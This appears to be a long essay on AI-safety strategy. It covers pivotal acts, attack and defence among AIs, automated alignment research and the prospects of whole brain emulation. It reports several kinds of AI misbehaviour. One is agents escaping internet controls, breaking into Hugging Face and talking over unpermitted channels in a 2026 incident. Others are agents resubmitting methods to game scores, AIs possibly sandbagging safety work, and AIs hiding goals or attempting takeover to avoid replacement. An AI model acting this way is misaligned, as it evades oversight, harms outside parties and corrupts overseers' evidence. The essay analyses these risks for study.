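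On this view, people want pivotal acts because they are pessimistic about alignment. They expect AI to be capable of some drastic act long before anyone can trust it with research and industrial growth. If they could trust it with both, later projects would be much less frightening.

Whether a head start gives lasting safety depends on how fast rivals grow and how many resources defence takes. In a simple model, a civilisation's industry doubles every year, so a ten-year lead gives it about 1,000 times the resources of a newcomer. A newcomer that grows at the same rate never catches up. One that doubles its resources every six months catches up in ten years, unless someone stops it first. A misaligned AI might well grow faster than its opponents if they hesitate to cover the Moon with factories and it doesn't. Even a thousandfold advantage isn't enough if stopping an attack takes 10,000 times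 the resources of launching one.

Otto doubts that people would let the growth happen. An AI aligned with humans would have to wait for their consent before building an industrial base in space, and he expects most people to find the prospect terrifying and want to restrain the AI. He also thinks AI might be able to take over the world before it could build such a base. *The industrial explosion* partly supports this worry about timing. It argues that robots take longer to make more robots than AI takes to make smarter AI, so explosive industrial growth would start later and be slower than explosive growth in intelligence. At first, AI would mostly direct human workers. AI could therefore be far more intelligent than humans for a dangerous period before the defences exist.

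The commenter replied that countries might have little choice about growing, because whichever grew fastest could soon disarm its nuclear rivals safely. The others would have to make a deal with it or grow just as quickly. This is a plausible answer to Otto's doubt about consent, but it makes the plan look much less peaceful. A country that could disarm all its rivals would have the power to carry out a pivotal act, even if it never used that power.

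Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, emphasise that an aligned AI defending against a hostile one would have to obey the law, while the hostile AI could hack into servers, steal money and manipulate people. An AI that worked for a private security company could do little outside its clients' systems. An AI police force could act only after a crime, and only in its own country. An AI army could act abroad but might start a war. The defenders would also have advantages, such as legal access to money and the cooperation of the authorities, and governments could change the law. But if a hostile AI could take over by persuasion alone, without committing a crime, the police might have no grounds to act until it was too late.

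Otto and SammyDMartin recommend several overlapping layers of defence. If each of three independent layers misses 10% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. But layers help only against attacks that have to pass through them. If an attacker can win in any one of five domains, and the defence has an independent 90% chance of holding in each, the chance that it holds in all five is only 59%. Otto and SammyDMartin call a version of this the *single domain theorem*: the entire defence fails if attackers can win in one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, so its importance depends on whether any such domain exists.

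Otto and SammyDMartin think that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cybersecurity, though they call these ratings speculative. Those advantages are a problem for the years before the defences exist. The ratings are weaker evidence about a civilisation with vastly more resources, the case the commenter had in mind. Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain, and that a world with many AIs could face an existential threat even if researchers had solved alignment.

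This strategy probably requires better alignment than any other, because people would have to trust AI with security forces and with designing its own successors. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* is very pessimistic that humans with helper AIs could defend themselves against a ruthless autonomous AI. It is less pessimistic if the defenders are autonomous too, since they could invent technology and improve themselves without waiting for humans. But autonomous AIs are also the ones that need ambitious value learning.

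A commenter on the essay replied that helpers could have a great deal of autonomy too. To speed up research thirtyfold, AI would have to automate at least 97% of the tasks, and humans might monitor only 1% of what it does. Humans could still switch off the servers, or retrain the AI if they saw it misbehave. This autonomy would make helpers far more competitive, but people would be relying on work they had mostly not checked.

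### Could anyone align such an AI in time?

Yudkowsky thinks that people could solve alignment if they had a century and could try again after every failure. In *AGI ruin* he argues that they will have neither, since other developers will soon catch up with the leader, and the first serious failure with a sufficiently powerful AI will kill everyone. Developers have to train an AI in conditions where mistakes are survivable, and then rely on it in conditions where they aren't. An AI may behave well in training because it has no real opportunity to do anything else, or because it understands that its developers are watching. Nobody can practise a worldwide pivotal act a thousand times and learn from the failures.

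Otto and SammyDMartin think misaligned AIs may try to take over before they are strong enough to succeed. An AI that expects its developers to replace it within months might prefer a small chance of success to none, and an overconfident AI might misjudge its chances. If they are right, developers could learn a lot about misalignment from the failed attempts and correct their methods before they had to trust an AI with a pivotal task.

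But these failures would mostly reveal AIs that were impatient or overconfident. An AI that hid its goals and waited would give no such warning, and fixing the visible problems might leave developers with more AIs that do this. Yudkowsky accepts that developers could deliberately produce some later problems early and study them, but only if they correctly predict what those problems will be. Early failures should still make us more optimistic than his argument suggests, especially if they reveal how an AI came to have the wrong goals. Developers would also have to be willing to stop and make changes, even while competitors carried on.

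The commenter who favours growth doesn't really answer Yudkowsky on this point. The commenter shows what people could do with an AI they could trust to run research and industry, but not that they will have one before someone builds a dangerous AI. Otto thinks people are less likely to solve alignment and then carry out a successful pivotal act than to regulate hardware or data well enough. He admits that it's hard to put numbers on either.

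A limited AI is most useful if people can align an AI well enough for one task but not for everything else. If they can't manage even one task, the plan fails. If they can soon trust AI with research and industry, they may not need the plan. The case for a limited AI therefore depends on people achieving single-task alignment well before broader alignment, and before anyone builds a misaligned AI that can take over. Yudkowsky did more than anyone to promote this strategy, but he is very pessimistic about it because he thinks even single-task alignment is far beyond current methods.

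## Could an AI too weak to be dangerous do enough?

If nobody can yet align a powerful AI for even one task, developers might try to use an AI too weak to hurt anyone. Its goals wouldn't matter much, because it couldn't achieve them against people's wishes. A *weak pivotal act* is a pivotal act done with an AI like this. Yudkowsky says in *AGI ruin* that there are none, which he thinks is why people's searches for one had failed.

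### Why Yudkowsky thinks there are none

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A pivotal act must stop every other project from building an AGI that destroys the world, including projects that don't exist yet.
2. People can't do this without AI, because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop.
3. So an AI would have to do something that its makers couldn't do, or even work out how to do.
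4. An AI that can do this is dangerous unless its makers have aligned it.
5. Therefore no AI that is safe only because it is weak can carry out a pivotal act.

He thinks one plan that falls short is deploying GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He expects another lab would still destroy the world six months later. Even if someone stopped that lab, an open-source group might do it within another year.

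One of Yudkowsky's readers added that a pivotal act has to disrupt the plans of rival labs, which presumably protect themselves about as well as the AI's makers do. An AI that could do this could therefore disrupt its makers' plans too, and could probably take control of the data centre it runs in. The reader accepts that this wouldn't directly end the world, but the makers could no longer count on the AI being weak.

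This argument is strongest if the AI stops rivals by breaking into their computers. If it instead designs a cheap device for detecting large training runs, and governments install the device and send inspectors, then the rivals stop because their governments force them to. The AI has no similar power over its makers, unless it can persuade a government to shut them down.

Another reader argued that an AI this weak can't do anything a committed group of people couldn't, so anyone who could name a weak pivotal act wouldn't need the AI. But ten thousand copies of an AI no cleverer than a good researcher could do ten thousand researcher-years of work in a year, which very few groups could afford to pay people to do. It's less clear whether that many copies working together would still be weak.

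### Where the argument is open to dispute

People could stop the other projects themselves, using a design, proof or forecast that the AI produced, although Yudkowsky assumes that the AI must do it. He replies that a much smarter AI could probably manipulate people through anything they read. That's a good reason not to ask a superintelligence for advice, but a much weaker objection to asking an AI of roughly human ability, since people can check at least some of its work.

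He also assumes that an AI powerful enough to be useful would be dangerous in general, but an AI may be excellent at mathematics and poor at manipulating people. The danger also depends on everyone else's defences. An AI that could take over a world with bad computer security might be harmless in one with good security, so people can raise the level of capability at which an AI becomes dangerous.

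Finally, the argument assumes that other developers won't stop when they see evidence of the danger. One reader asked why anyone would resort to nanotechnology before trying hundreds of conversations with the heads of the leading labs. Others replied that companies in several countries would all have to agree, that cheating would be profitable and hard to detect, and that nobody knows exactly which research is dangerous. These are serious obstacles, but AI could reduce some of them by making the risks easier to measure and agreements easier to verify.

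Yudkowsky is probably right that no weak AI could stop every rival by itself, but weak AIs might still be able to help people do it.

### Many small improvements instead of one act

In his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes using AI to improve people's ability to build AI safely, judge how risky it is, and hold back when it's too risky. AI could do alignment research and strengthen computer security. It could also forecast risks, a convenient task to train for because forecasts can be checked against what happens. And it could help rival countries negotiate, or develop ways to monitor the chips used for training.

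Carlsmith calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many people and AIs each contribute something and no single contribution has to be dramatic. In Critch's terms, it would be a pivotal process.

But AI also speeds up research on making AI more capable. Suppose that at today's pace, solving alignment would take 100 years and someone would build a dangerous AI in ten. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the dangerous AI arrives in one year. By then, researchers have done ten years' worth of alignment work, the same amount as they would have done without AI. If AI makes alignment research twenty times faster but capabilities research only twice as fast, researchers have five years and solve alignment just in time.

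Alignment research may also be harder to speed up. If AI did 90% of the work instantly but people still had to do the other 10% at their old pace, the research would go only ten times faster. Checking and interpreting results could easily account for that 10%.

AI-assisted research would be pivotal if it produced a method of aligning superintelligence in time, and every lab then either adopted the method or stopped. Better forecasts and monitoring would be pivotal if they let governments enforce a worldwide halt that they otherwise couldn't. In both cases AI would supply something otherwise missing, which is one of Yudkowsky's tests for a pivotal act. But if AI only helps safety researchers write code faster, and helps everyone else just as much, it's one input among many.

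Carlsmith hopes for a *sweet spot*, a stage at which AIs can radically improve safety work but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. Developers would try to stay at this stage as long as possible and do as much safety work as they could. He isn't sure they will get the chance. Yudkowsky thinks, roughly, that there is no such stage. Even if there is one, AI might pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit.

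A commenter on the essay points out that some developers can safely handle more capable AIs than others, and that humanity's survival depends on every developer. A careful lab that builds only AIs it can handle safely therefore achieves little unless its work also protects people from careless labs' AIs.

Carlsmith takes three objections to the whole approach most seriously. People may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety work is any good. A power-seeking AI may deliberately do worse at safety work than at other tasks. And an AI capable enough to help may already be able to take over. He also worries that AI will be able to automate capabilities research long before it can help much with safety.

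### How well can AI do alignment research?

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of the three of whom worked at Anthropic. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix in small open models. These included deception, power seeking, and *sycophancy*, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

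Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of the literature, propose a training method, write the code and train the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on several tests, and the agents could see each other's scores before they tried again. The rules forbade them to use test data or copy a stronger model's answers.

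A method's score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closed. The best methods scored between 26% and 96%, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026). For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

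Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Starting other agents with a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

The comparison was very uneven, though. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test it and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, we would expect the best of 150 to score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The humans supplied about four methods for each failure, and we would expect the best of four to score only one standard deviation above. Researchers at the leading labs might also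 have had better ideas than the humans in the study. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, and suggest that humans choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and humans then refine them.

A smaller experiment is closer to what Carlsmith has in mind, because a weaker AI helped train a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With Sonnet's best solution, which used only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

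Anthropic announced the work under the title *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), but the paper's own title omits "reliably" and covers only "well-characterized" failures. The narrower title is more accurate. The agents needed tests that humans had already chosen and checked, and people can't write such tests for failures they haven't thought of. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise.

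An earlier Anthropic experiment is a further reason for caution. Nine copies of Claude looked for ways to let a weak model train a stronger one, a small version of humans supervising a superintelligence. The copies recovered 97% of the stronger model's potential, while two human researchers had recovered 23% after a week, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. But when Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

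### Research without a score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Opus 4.8 on research questions that had no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ too much from the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and access to GPUs. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

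They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing problems with their computers, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. But the agents lacked judgement. They gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small and unconvincing experiments, and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction.

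Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Opus 4.8 did the research in both this study and the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, so the very different results probably reflect the tasks more than the model. In mid-2026, AI was good at searching for a solution when someone else had defined success, but poor at deciding what to investigate and when an answer was good enough. Aligning a superintelligence requires a lot of that judgement, because no one can safely run the decisive test.

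*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could make people confident in a misaligned AI even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Training rewards AIs for research that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

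Shared mistakes matter because a safety assessment has to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose five experiments all suggest that an AI is safe, and each has an independent 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all five are misleading is about 1 in 3,000. But if there's also a 5% chance that a shared assumption makes them all misleading, that rises to at least 1 in 20. The agents that Chen and colleagues used were far from independent. When the agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of their methods used versions of the same basic technique.

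Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Their monitoring worked well enough for this experiment, but they note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### The Hugging Face incident

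A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this to agents that were running under reduced safeguards and took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents also communicated with each other through channels they had no permission to use.

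The incident supports the argument that an AI able to disrupt other organisations could also disrupt its makers, since these agents did both. It also shows that an AI too weak for a pivotal act can still be dangerous. Nobody thinks these agents could have stopped every other AI project, but they broke into another company without any human telling them to.

It's also a bad sign for the sweet spot. OpenAI describes the main model involved as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed at open-ended research when Kirgis and colleagues tested it. Models of similar scale can have different abilities, but this at least suggests AI may become good at breaking out of restrictions before it becomes good at the harder parts of alignment research.

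But the incident doesn't rule out an AI that is capable enough to be useful and too weak to be dangerous. These agents were far from able to disempower humanity, and better safeguards might have stopped them much earlier. They also seem to have been trying to do well on a test, not to gain power for its own sake. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their own study, so useful agents don't always cheat. Still, anyone who plans to rely on moderately capable AIs now has to allow for them sometimes ignoring the limits people set.

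People did respond to the evidence. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", delayed training runs for its most advanced models and strengthened its safeguards. It also let three people from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spend a total of six days at OpenAI investigating, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that this might be the last such warning. By October the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was writing, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, of a "growing consensus" for slowing the advance of AI, though he said competition from new Google and Meta models might complicate this.

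So it's too pessimistic to assume that developers will ignore all evidence of danger. But a delay at one company does much less than stopping every project would, and the evidence came from an accident that could have been worse.

Some people conclude that AI can't do this work safely until humans have made radical progress on alignment on their own. Carlsmith reports that MIRI's leaders, including Yudkowsky, went further in early 2024. They thought humanity should enhance human minds, for example by uploading them, before attempting alignment. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help now, because he is fairly optimistic about automated alignment research and expects a long worldwide pause to be hard to achieve. He also thinks AI could help enhance human minds by speeding up the science needed for whole brain emulation.

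## What does whole brain emulation require, and how near is it?

Whole brain emulation is at an early stage, and nobody can yet emulate even a worm. To emulate a particular person, engineers would have to preserve and scan the brain, trace its neurons and their connections, work out how each one behaves, and run the resulting model with a body and surroundings, real or simulated.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap for emulating a brain after a workshop in Oxford. It distinguishes a *simulation*, which reproduces only a system's outward behavior, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very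 well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory if the writer did.

### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom think engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. The engineers would need a list of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

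Whole brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*, meaning that its behavior can be predicted without tracking details below some level. An engineer can predict what a computer will do from its bits, without following the electric currents underneath, but nobody can do the same for a turbulent fluid, because small swirls keep changing the large ones.

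The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. The computing power needed to run a human brain in real time varies enormously across those three levels. The table gives the roadmap's estimates and converts them into numbers of Nvidia H100 chips. The conversion uses the speed of 67 trillion operations a second per chip assumed in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with the help of an AI model.

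| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and the state of its connections | 10¹⁸ | 15,000 |
| 5 | Also the ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 150 million |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 150 billion |

(The roadmap's inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the figure in its table.) The memo uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will equal about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. So a level 4 emulation would need a large data centre, level 5 nearly four times all the AI chips in the world, and level 6 thousands of times as many.

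Recent estimates for a fairly detailed model are much lower than the level 5 figure. Sandberg and Bostrom divided each neuron into about 10,000 compartments. A model with five compartments per neuron, which the memo's author takes from Zanichelli and colleagues, needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The author thinks that shortcuts, such as updating a connection only when a signal arrives, could cut this to 10¹⁸ or less. Memory would then be the main limit, and one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. It is still unclear whether five compartments are enough.

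Simulating the body and surroundings would take much less computation than emulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that convincing sights, sounds and sensations would take several hundred trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of the level 4 figure.

### Making the map

Every method that can show individual connections throughout a brain destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which.

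An electron microscope shows shapes very well but reveals little about chemistry. It can't distinguish between the receptor proteins that help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. In *expansion microscopy*, technicians swell the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can see the connections, and attach coloured labels to particular proteins. This could provide much of the missing chemical information, but nobody has yet used it to map a brain in full.

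Biologists published the first complete connectome in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The FlyWire project finished mapping an adult female fruit fly's brain in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In 2025, another group published a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system.

In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments of the brain. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections in it, but by January 2025 people had corrected the software's tracing of the main output fibres for only about 1,700 neurons. In a similar piece of human cortex, people had fully corrected the tracing of 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

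### Why a wiring diagram isn't an emulation

Nobody has faithfully emulated the worm, even though its wiring was mapped forty years ago. One problem is that signals also travel outside the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their direct connections.

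The map also doesn't show how individual neurons respond to their inputs, and researchers have directly measured these responses in few of the worm's neurons. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and a body, which crawls towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its developers checked only five representative neurons against electrical recordings from single cells. They then adjusted the connections until the activity of the whole network resembled recordings from real worms. Very different connection settings can produce similar activity, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the model's settings are right.

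The fruit fly gives more reason for optimism. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire map to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons. The model neurons were very simple, and a single adjustable number set the strength of all connections. The researchers chose that number using one known feeding response. The model matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. Adjusting one number could hardly have produced all those matches, so the wiring must contain a lot of information about how these circuits work.

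But the neurons in this model are silent until someone stimulates them, while a real fly's brain is always active. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons, and treats dopamine as an ordinary excitatory signal. Feeding and grooming are fairly simple reactions, and a model that predicts them might fail badly at predicting courtship or learning.

Learning is probably the hardest part to emulate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes the rules by which neurons respond within milliseconds, which are well understood, from the rules by which connections change over hours and days. Microscopes that resolve every connection destroy the tissue, so researchers can't watch the same connections change throughout a living brain. Most existing models keep the connections fixed. A human emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly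 for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

Slightly wrong rules could cause a subtler failure. The memo compares the result to a person who has taken a drug for years and is still recognisable, but whose learning, emotions and personality have changed. This would matter a great deal if people had chosen to emulate someone because they trusted that person's judgement.

### What would count as an uploaded animal?

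A lifelike simulated animal is poor evidence that anyone has uploaded a real one. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues presented a simulated fly that walks, flies and makes rapid turns. An artificial neural network, trained partly by imitating the paths of real flies, controls it. The simulation looks more like a living fly than Shiu's model, which has no body, but it is much further from being an emulation.

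Someone could combine the two by having a brain model based on a real map drive a realistic body, but they would still have to show that the behaviour comes mainly from the brain model and not from the trained controller. To claim that they had uploaded a particular fly, they would also need to show that the model shares that fly's habits. Researchers could test this, because genetically identical flies differ in lasting ways, such as whether they tend to turn left or right. Nothing that Zanichelli and colleagues describe passes this test. The most advanced simulation of a whole animal, according to the 2026 memo, is BAAIWorm, which can't learn and isn't a copy of any particular worm.

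To judge an emulation properly, researchers would also need a record of the original brain's activity. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling them apart. The closest attempts use young zebrafish, which are transparent. The ZAPBench dataset, from 2025, covers two hours of activity in over 70,000 of one fish's roughly 100,000 neurons, as it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. Researchers are mapping the connections of the same fish, which will let them test directly how well wiring predicts activity. But the recording has only about one frame a second, and the fastest neurons are roughly a hundred times too quick for this kind of imaging.

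Light scatters too much in a mouse brain to show single neurons more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Researchers have recorded around a million of its roughly 70 million neurons at once, near the surface. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that people will have to learn from small animals how structure determines behaviour, and then infer the behaviour of mammalian neurons from their shapes, connections and proteins. The MICrONS cube is useful for this because researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons before mapping the tissue. But nobody knows yet how well such inferences will work for a whole brain.

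### From a fly to a human

The largest nervous system fully mapped so far is the male fly's, with about 166,000 neurons in 0.054 cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map. The memo estimates that 20 fast electron microscopes would need four years to scan a mouse brain. The table applies both estimates to all three animals.

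| | Neurons | Volume | Time with one microscope | Cost at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male fruit fly | 166,000 | 0.054 mm³ | 3 days | $17 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 mm³ | 80 years | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million mm³ | 190,000 years | $8.6 trillion |

The scanning times may be optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues think scanning a whole mouse brain would take 40 to 50 microscopes five years, or at least 200 years with one microscope. At that rate, one microscope would take about half a million years to scan a human brain.

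The cost per neuron might also be far too low for humans, because a human brain has about 43 times as much tissue per neuron as a fly's. If the cost rose in proportion to the tissue, mapping a human brain would cost about $370 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

Most of the cost of mapping a brain is paying people to correct the software's tracing of neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing $7–21 billion. Correcting the FlyWire map of a fruit fly's brain took 33 person-years. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take 20 million person-years.

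Better software could remove most of this cost. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest methods make at least ten times fewer errors of the most important kinds, and bring the cost of correction down to about the cost of imaging. According to the memo, imaging a human brain with electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion. If correcting the tracing cost the same, the map would cost about $200 billion, a small fraction of $8.6 trillion. The memo also suggests that expansion microscopy with much faster optics might reduce the cost of imaging to $4 billion, but nobody has combined the fast optics with the necessary resolution.

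These figures cover only the map. To find the rules of learning, researchers might grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure how they change. The memo's author estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. No one knows how many they would need. They wouldn't have to pay the full amount again for each new person, since people's brains probably differ much more in their wiring than in these rules.

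### Would emulation arrive before advanced AI?

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, if level 5 is detailed enough. They based this mainly on the falling price of computing. Computing has since improved greatly, but Zanichelli and colleagues now regard the shortage of data about real brains as a more fundamental limit. A forecast based on the price of chips therefore gives little idea of when emulation will arrive.

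The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". But according to an overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, faithful emulations of flies, bees and small fish are increasingly plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. On those forecasts, AGI comes before emulation, probably by a decade or more. The memo isn't independent evidence about emulation, because it relies mostly on Zanichelli and colleagues, and many of its calculations were done with an AI model. But errors of a few years wouldn't close the gap. If AGI arrives only around 2050, the two technologies might arrive at about the same time.

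Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and the field receives only tens of millions of dollars a year, according to a guess in the memo. If governments spent as much on brain emulation as companies spend on AI, it could arrive much sooner, though researchers would still need experience they can only gain by working through worms, flies and mice.

### If emulation needs help from AI

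AI already traces neurons, which doesn't require general intelligence. People can score its tracings against a careful human one, and AI agents did well on this kind of scorable work in the alignment experiments described earlier. Deciding which biological details matter requires more judgement, and people can't yet score the answers.

Even a superintelligence would have to wait for physical experiments. Neurons take months to mature in a dish, and preparing a human brain for scanning takes several weeks. Researchers would also want to emulate at least one mouse successfully before destroying a human brain. The memo estimates that all this would take at least six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year.

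So if human emulation requires superintelligent help, it can't make the first superintelligence safe. People would already need an AI they could trust with the science, or at least one whose work they could check. They would also have to get through the extra year, which carries a 10% chance of catastrophe in the earlier example of five risky AI projects a year, unless someone stops the other projects first. Emulated people might then help make the world permanently safe, but someone else would have to prevent a catastrophe until they exist.

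### If emulation needs a slowdown

The alternative is to delay AI until people can develop emulation without it. If human emulation would take 30 years and AGI would otherwise arrive in 10, the delay would have to last 20 years, or longer if emulated researchers needed time to do anything useful. The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 would give the field only 14 years, which is probably too short without a very large increase in funding.

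The terms of the delay would matter as much as its length. A ban on all advanced AI research might also stop people from improving the software that traces neurons, while a narrower ban could allow that work. Without better software, mapping a human brain could cost trillions of dollars.

Emulation also needs the hardware that many people want to restrict. Burning all GPUs would destroy the chips most likely to run the emulations that MIRI's leaders hoped for. A treaty limiting large clusters of AI chips would cause a similar problem, since one emulation might need 20,000 chips. Governments would have to make an exception for emulation, and their inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was running a human mind or training a dangerous AI.

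## Could emulated researchers make the world safe?

Anyone with working brain emulation, whether through an AI's help or a long delay, could use it to give a few alignment researchers far more time than anyone else. In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the emulations 10,000 times faster than normal. They do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year, and each experiences a century in less than four days.

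When the fifty emulated researchers start work, alignment is still unsolved, rival labs are carrying on as before, and the researchers might fail. Yudkowsky still calls the act pivotal because it changes what decides the outcome. The researchers had been racing everyone else at equal speed, with little time to check their work, but now they have almost unlimited time and nobody else has emulations.

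Emulated researchers don't need to stop their rivals while they work, because the rivals make little progress in that time. In the earlier example of five risky AI projects a year, the chance of a catastrophe during those four days is about 0.1%. If the same researchers spent a century on the problem at ordinary speed, a catastrophe in the meantime would be almost certain. But persuading the other labs to adopt a solution would still happen at ordinary speed.

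### How much of the extra time would be useful?

Everything outside seems 10,000 times slower to the fifty emulated researchers. If an outside colleague answers a message in ten minutes, they wait almost ten weeks for the reply. A program that runs for one second on an ordinary computer takes nearly three hours of their time. A half-hour training run, like those of Anthropic's automated researchers, would last about seven months for them.

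So emulated researchers would be best at work they can do in their heads or on paper, such as proving theorems, checking arguments and designing experiments. The table shows how long a century of research would take if some of it had to happen in the physical world at normal speed, and the chance that one of the five projects a year causes a catastrophe before the research is finished.

| Share of the work done outside | Calendar time | Chance of catastrophe |
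|---|---|---|
| None | 4 days | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 40 days | 1% |
| 1% | 1 year | 10% |
| 10% | 10 years | 64% |

The figure of 500,000 researcher-years also assumes that fifty people make progress fifty times as fast as one. If half the work consists of steps that each depend on the one before, fifty people are only about twice as fast as one, and the figure falls to about 20,000. Running the emulations faster would speed up these steps, but adding copies wouldn't. Half a million copies at ordinary speed would also supply 500,000 researcher-years a year, yet they would still need thirty years to develop an idea that takes thirty years of consecutive thought.

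Computing power also limits how fast emulations could run. If one emulation needs 15,000 H100 chips to run in real time, and speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run fifty people at about 53 times normal speed. A subjective century would take nearly two years. The AI in Yudkowsky's example can build molecular machines, so perhaps it could build much better computers. Without an AI like that, a 10,000-fold speed-up looks very optimistic.

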